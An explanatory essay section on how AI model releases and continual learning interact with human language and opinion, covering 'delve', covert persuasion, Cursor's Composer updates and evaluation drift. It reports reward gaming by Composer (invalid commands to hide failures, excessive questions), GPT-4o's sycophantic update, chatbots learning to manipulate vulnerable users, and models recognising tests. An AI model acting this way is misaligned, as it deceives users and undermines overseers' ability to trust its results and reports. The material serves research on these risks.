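This evidence is suggestive at best. It rests on only three dates, and anything else that changed at about the same time could have produced a kink. Even if a release caused a kink, it may not have done so through the loop. If an update makes a chatbot better at one task, people will bring it more of that task, and their messages will become more alike even if the new version learned nothing from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the changes occurred, and propose randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run on a large scale. Giving the old version to some users and the new one to others on the same day would remove most of these doubts.

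### The version-tracking test

*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) makes a prediction called version tracking. When a new model version uses an expression much more or much less than the old one did, people's own use should later move in the same direction, with larger changes among people more exposed to the model.

The prediction would lose support if people's use consistently changed before the model's, or if heavily exposed groups showed no corresponding change under otherwise comparable conditions. Han recommends measuring each model version's habits by running the same prompts many times with the same settings, and measuring people's habits where no model can be supplying the words, as in spontaneous speech.

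The rise of "delve" in podcasts partly meets this standard. Speech followed the model, and the effect was largest in the fields where exposure was probably greatest. But ChatGPT's launch introduced a new technology, not a new version of an existing one. The use of "via" and "together" does appear to follow versions, although only in papers that models may have helped to write. The decline of "delve" in abstracts is a possible counterexample because it began before GPT-4o. In that case, people would have changed before OpenAI's free model did.

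Han points out that models began using "delve" less at about the same time as the public learned to recognise it as typical of AI, so the word's history can't separate the effects of the two changes. A companion prediction might separate them. Among words that models favour equally, those that people recognise as typical of AI should be more likely to level off or decline. Researchers could compare words that models have stopped using without much public notice with widely recognised AI words that models still use. The first group should decline in speech if people mainly copy models, and the second should decline if people mainly avoid words they associate with AI.

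Testing whether language changes in step with model releases has become harder since ChatGPT's early days. GPT-3.5 dominated the market for about 18 months, which gave its characteristic wording time to spread and researchers time to measure it. At OpenAI's current release pace, monthly podcast data would provide only two or three data points per version. People also use several versions from several developers at once, and Geng and colleagues found signs that different developers' models are becoming harder to tell apart. A test would work best on a large, abrupt change in models' wording that then lasts for a year or more.

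### Opinions

Changing word choice takes little effort, and people may do it without noticing. Political views seem much harder to shift this way. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an openly persuasive one.

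Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force anyone to have.

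The covert chatbot may have had a smaller effect partly because it had fewer chances to argue, since it could do so only when the policy came up naturally. A model's political leanings would normally reach people in the same way, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what an ordinary release might do. Eight weeks is slightly less than OpenAI's average release interval, so even a version built to change people's minds on a subject would move its users by only about a point before its successor arrived.

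A shift of one point in eight weeks is faster than most changes in public opinion, and about four times as fast as the long rise in American support for same-sex marriage. If covert influence added up at a constant rate, it would reach more than 6 points in a year, but an eight-week experiment can't show whether it does. The experiment also differs from real influence because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. Supporters and opponents of the policy therefore moved in opposite directions, and much of the effect on average opinion would cancel out. A model that leaned the same way with everyone would push the average in one direction for as long as successive versions had the same lean.

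## What would change if models learned continually?

Continual learning means updating a model from new experience while people are using it, instead of only before a release. If a model's weights changed all the time, nobody would have to wait for the next release, and people would have no fixed version to get used to. How much difference continual learning would make depends on whether the updates change the weights and how late the evidence behind them arrives.

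### Notes or new weights?

An AI system can improve with use while its weights stay the same. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts three things as continual learning: saved memories, instructions that an AI agent revises itself, and updated weights. If a customer-service agent keeps getting a refund rule wrong, the company could save a note with the right rule, have the agent revise its instructions, or train the model on the corrected conversations.

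Notes and instructions are much easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. If a retrieved document causes harm, someone can delete it, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from weights reliably. However, the model has to reread its notes in every session, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this limit matters less than many people suppose. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a model can read a million tokens at once, which might take a person days or weeks, and that this ability, combined with ordinary training, might be enough for most purposes.

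Updating weights is difficult because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers. Training it on new data can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the usual workarounds. Developers mix old data with new, or they freeze the base model and train a small set of extra weights, a method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

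Google researchers have proposed more radical designs. Their Titans architecture adds a small memory module whose weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Their later Nested Learning updates some of a model's layers quickly and others slowly. The test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

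### What developers had deployed by late 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the leading chatbots do not have weights that keep changing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still sell their general models as named versions. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra still listed a failure to solve continual learning among the things that could hold AI back. Amodei's more cautious forecast, a "good chance" of a solution within a year or two of February 2026, remains open.

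Memory and notes are more developed than weight updates. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. It finds that many systems already save memories, analyze records of their past use and propose better instructions, often for a person to approve. It expects routine weight updates to begin with high-volume work where feedback is clear. Before allowing them elsewhere, companies will want to know how to handle privacy, forgetting and deliberately poisoned data, and how to reverse a bad update.

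Douglas's forecast seems more plausible to people who think notes are enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expected that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. But the difference between notes and training still matters for the relationship between models and culture, because a note about one customer's habits affects only that customer's sessions unless the developer later trains the model on it.

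### How Cursor updates a model every few hours

At least one widely used product does update shared weights from live use. Cursor, a coding tool, has a model called Composer that writes and edits programs. SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of reinforcement learning with four steps:

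1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current checkpoint, and converts the users' responses into rewards.
2. A training program works out how to adjust all the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.
3. Cursor tests the new weights, partly on its own coding benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

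A cycle takes about five hours. The weights still change in steps, but the release interval, *T*, is hours instead of months. The short cycle also helps training, because the rewards come from the model that Cursor is adjusting, or one almost identical to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The details of the reward are easier to see in an earlier system. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the chance *p* that the user will accept it is at least 25%. Cursor could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then

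0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also took account of the size of the edit. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, if they had the same number of opportunities. The gain came almost entirely from sparing them suggestions they would have rejected.

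Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting levels or margins of error.

The base model changes far less often than the checkpoints. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, continued pretraining it on code-rich data, and then applied reinforcement learning. Composer 2 launched around 20 March 2026, according to a statement from Kimi's developers reproduced by Willison (2026). Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint, although Cursor announced that it was also training a much larger model from scratch.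 At one update every five hours, a base model used for 30 days could be the basis for 144 successive checkpoints. A habit of the base model could persist through all of them if users never reacted to it.

### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. Composer often has to issue commands, such as one to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as negative examples.

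The other exploit was harder to recognise as a fault because it involved asking the user questions, which is often the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more and more, and the share of responses that contained edits was falling steeply when Cursor changed the reward. More frequent updates speed up a runaway trend like this one.

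Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work notice the cheating, so each exploit becomes in effect "a bug report". This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and an exploit shows that it hasn't. The examples also give the argument limited support, because Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring its own statistics and doesn't say how it found the broken commands.

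Users are probably better at exposing faults in a model's code than in most of its other output, because a program that doesn't run annoys whoever needs it, while someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may be very pleased with a bad answer.

### Would mismatch disappear?

With continuous updates, the *T*/2 term would drop out of the mismatch formula, leaving *v*(*A* + *D*). In the earlier example of a leading model with a five-year-old corpus, this would shorten the 65-month lag by only one month.

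A model that keeps learning has no fixed corpus, but its memory of old data has the same effect as corpus age. Suppose its position *m* keeps moving towards culture as it was a time *D* ago, *c*(*t* − *D*), and takes a time τ to complete about 63% of any correction:

d*m*/d*t* = (*c*(*t* − *D*) − *m*)/τ

If culture moves at a steady speed *v*, the model ends up a distance *v*(τ + *D*) behind it, so τ replaces *A*. A model that retains old data strongly enough that τ is five years is as far behind as one trained on a five-year-old corpus. Reducing τ brings the model closer to the present but makes it forget faster, except where it can tell from context that an old habit still applies.

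Cursor's feedback reaches the weights within hours, so both *D* and τ can be short for the behaviour it covers. But the feedback consists of reactions to what Composer does. If programmers delete every call to an obsolete library, Composer can soon learn to avoid it. It learns much less from the rewards about a new library that it never uses, or about a change in attitudes unrelated to code. A single model could therefore be hours behind its users in some respects and years behind in others.

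### Who would lead?

Zrnic and colleagues proved that the side that updates less often becomes the leader, under certain assumptions about how both sides learn. If a model updated every five hours, a programmer who reconsiders their working habits once a month would go through 144 updates each time, which is comparable to the numbers in Zrnic and colleagues' simulations. Frequent updates could therefore make people the leaders by commitment. For example, programmers can keep deleting long comments from their code until the model stops writing them.

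One programmer would still have almost no influence on the model, but a large company would have more, especially if it had its own version. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would let each keep its own conventions while the model adapted.

People with bad intentions would have the same power. Transformer points out that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. They would be like spammers facing a quickly retrained filter. Groups that can coordinate and persist would have the advantage, whether or not they represent anyone else.

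Developers would still control some things that change slowly. Cursor, for example, can keep the same reward rule, tests and base model through a long series of checkpoints. Users can wait for a set of weights to be replaced, but the new weights would be trained with the same reward rule. A developer could therefore lose its lead in setting a model's particular habits but keep its lead in defining what counts as a good answer.

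### Oscillation when the data arrive late

Continuous updates would also change the two-line model of a phrase that people and AI models both use. Let *x* be how far people's use of the phrase is from its equilibrium. The AI model at any moment copies people's use as it was a time *D* earlier, so

d*x*/d*t* = λ(−*x*(*t*) + *bx*(*t* − *D*))

The first term pulls people back towards equilibrium, and the second is their reaction to the AI model. To find where swings begin to grow, suppose that *x* follows a wave of constant size and frequency ω. The equation then requires cos(ω*D*) = 1/*b* and ω = λ√(*b*² − 1). For *b* below −1, the swings therefore grow if *D* is longer than

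arccos(1/*b*) / (λ√(*b*² − 1))

with the angle in radians. For *b* = −1.5, the limit is about 2.06 adjustment times. The last column of the table applies the limits to a data delay of four months.

| Reaction strength *b* | Longest stable *D*, in adjustment times | Length of a cycle at that limit, in adjustment times | With *D* at 4 months, swings grow if people's adjustment time is below |
|---|---|---|---|
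| −1.2 | 3.85 | 9.5 | 1.0 months |
| −1.5 | 2.06 | 5.6 | 1.9 months |
| −2 | 1.21 | 3.6 | 3.3 months |
| −3 | 0.68 | 2.2 | 5.9 months |

Updating a model continuously instead of in separate releases helps somewhat. With *b* at −1.5, swings grow once *D* exceeds 2.06 adjustment times under continuous updates, compared with about 1.5 for separate releases whose data delay is twice the release interval. But if the data arrive four months late, people who react strongly and adjust within six or seven weeks could set off growing swings, each lasting most of a year, even with continuous updates.

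Shortening *D* is more effective. If the relevant feedback reached the weights in five hours, people would have to complete most of their reaction in under two and a half hours for swings to grow at *b* = −1.5, and few habits change that quickly. Keeping some old data also helps, as it does with separate releases. If the model's correction time τ equals one adjustment time, the limit on *D* rises from 2.06 to about 2.7 adjustment times, but lag also increases.

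All of this assumes that the AI model copies people. A model that learns from rewards may do something else.

### The incentive to change users

A system can get better responses by giving people more of what they want or by changing people until they are easier to please. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the mix of inputs it will later receive, as when a news recommender makes its readers more partisan. Many training methods ignore this possibility. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied when a system would start to exploit it.

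Their basic test is a game in which a program chooses at each step to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns more reward immediately but lowers the reward at the next step. A program that its designers intend to maximize only immediate reward should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up some reward now to improve its later situation. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the equivalent in a recommender would be accepting fewer clicks today to change readers so that they click more tomorrow.

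Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which an outer program runs several learners and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Some learners that were meant to maximise only immediate reward began to cooperate. The outer program compared rewards collected over many steps, so it favoured learners whose actions had increased their own later rewards, even though their individual objectives did not include those rewards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed the test in some cases.

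Their remedy was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment. When a learner changed its environment, another learner got the benefit, and the learners passed the test again. In a simulated recommendation site, the choice of articles affected users' interests and whether they came back. Population-based training made predictions more accurate there, partly by changing the users more.

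These experiments suggest that the incentive depends on how far into the future rewards extend, including any rewards implicit in how developers choose between versions, and that frequent updates alone don't create it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which leaves little time to earn reward by changing the programmer. A company that compared checkpoints by how many users were still subscribed three months later would be running something much closer to Krueger's outer program, even if each training step rewarded only the next reply.

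Later research found the effect in more realistic settings, though still with simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues argued that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences. They trained a model to predict those shifts before deployment, and showed that a recommender penalised for causing unwanted shifts could still keep people engaged.

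In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and treated the others normally. Someone testing such a chatbot with ordinary requests might therefore not notice the manipulation.

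### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had learned partly from users' ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the release, describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

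OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased it, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

The checks before release didn't stop it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

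OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

This was an ordinary release, so it shows what user feedback can do to weights without continual learning. It is also evidence that real users don't reliably expose a bad reward, because the A/B test used real users and their approval was part of the problem. Public complaints helped afterwards, but they came from people who could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If a model became slightly more flattering every five hours, users would have no such contrast.

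Reversing a bad update would also be harder. In the three days between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback, a model on Cursor's schedule could have had 14 updates, each trained on reactions to the one before. OpenAI had one earlier version to return to, but a developer with continual updates would have to work out which checkpoint was the last good one, and would lose anything useful the model had learned since.

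### Testing a model that keeps changing

Discrete releases give testers a fixed model to evaluate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the present sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. A government institute can test the frozen model, and the results remain valid until the next release because people use the same weights that the institute tested. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change.

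The Oxford Martin initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it gradually becomes more likely to agree whenever someone objects. After thousands of conversations, the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

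Cursor tests each checkpoint, which would catch a sudden failure. Slow drift is harder to catch if each version only has to be about as good as the one before. Suppose a benchmark can't detect a loss of a tenth of a percentage point. In the worst case, a model could lose that much at every update and pass every time, yet be 14 points worse after a month. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference version would reveal the decline.

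More frequent updates also create more chances for a serious fault to reach users. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that tests missed, six releases a year would carry about a 0.6% chance of at least one such fault. With an update every five hours, or 1,752 a year, the chance would be 83%. The real difference should be smaller, because a small update is less likely to cause a serious fault than a whole new version. Still, continual updates would need a much lower error rate per update to be equally safe, and they leave less time for people to try the model before everyone gets it.

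Testing all the time creates a further problem, because a model that learns from everything that happens to it also learns from its tests. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that machine-learning students are taught never to mix training and testing, and that earlier safety tests might stop being valid for a model that keeps learning. A developer can reduce the problem by testing a separate copy and discarding what it learns, but this doesn't help if the model has learned to recognise tests from ordinary use.

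The Oxford Martin initiative proposes several partial remedies:

- a limit on how far a deployed model may drift from the version that testers examined, with new tests if it goes further;
- detailed logs of what the model learned and when;
- separate weights for safety behaviour, which stay fixed while other weights learn;
- continuous monitoring by regulators instead of approval at one moment.

It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal remain intact after each update, which might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that the tools for this don't yet exist. Drift limits and logs need less new science, and they would restore part of what releases now provide automatically, since developers could go back to a stored reference version.

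### One model or many?

Composer's users all contribute to the same shared weights, but continual learning could also give each person or organisation its own. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features Engram, a startup that wants to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model can use it as a long-serving employee would. Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, argues in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) that continual learning is inseparable from specialisation, because its cost rises with how general the model has to be. Both companies' businesses would benefit from this future, so their forecasts deserve some caution.

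If they are right, copies of a model that start out identical would diverge as they learned from different people. Mismatch would then depend on which culture one compares a model with. A law firm's model could match the firm's habits almost perfectly while drifting away from how everyone else writes. A model trained on one person's reactions might still reflect that person's opinions from ten years ago, if the person still held them.

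Leadership would also become more local, since a single user could greatly influence a personal model. Personal models might confirm what their users already thought and rarely introduce outside ideas. Shared models spread a habit like the overuse of "delve" to millions of people at once. Separate models would spread fewer habits that widely, and any swings they caused would not coincide, so they would largely cancel out across the culture as a whole.

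How far models diverge depends on how developers build them. If each customer gets a small LoRA add-on to a common frozen base, the models still share the base's habits wherever the add-ons don't override them. The base would change only with new releases, even if each customer's add-on learned daily. Because an add-on fits only the base it was trained on, a customer who moved to a new base would have to train the add-on again, and so would need to keep the training data.

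Researchers would find it harder to measure the influence of models that learn continually. Studies of the word "delve" could test public versions of ChatGPT, but if millions of models diverged from one another, no public version would represent what people had been using. Researchers would need records of how each model changed, and permission to compare those records with its user's words.
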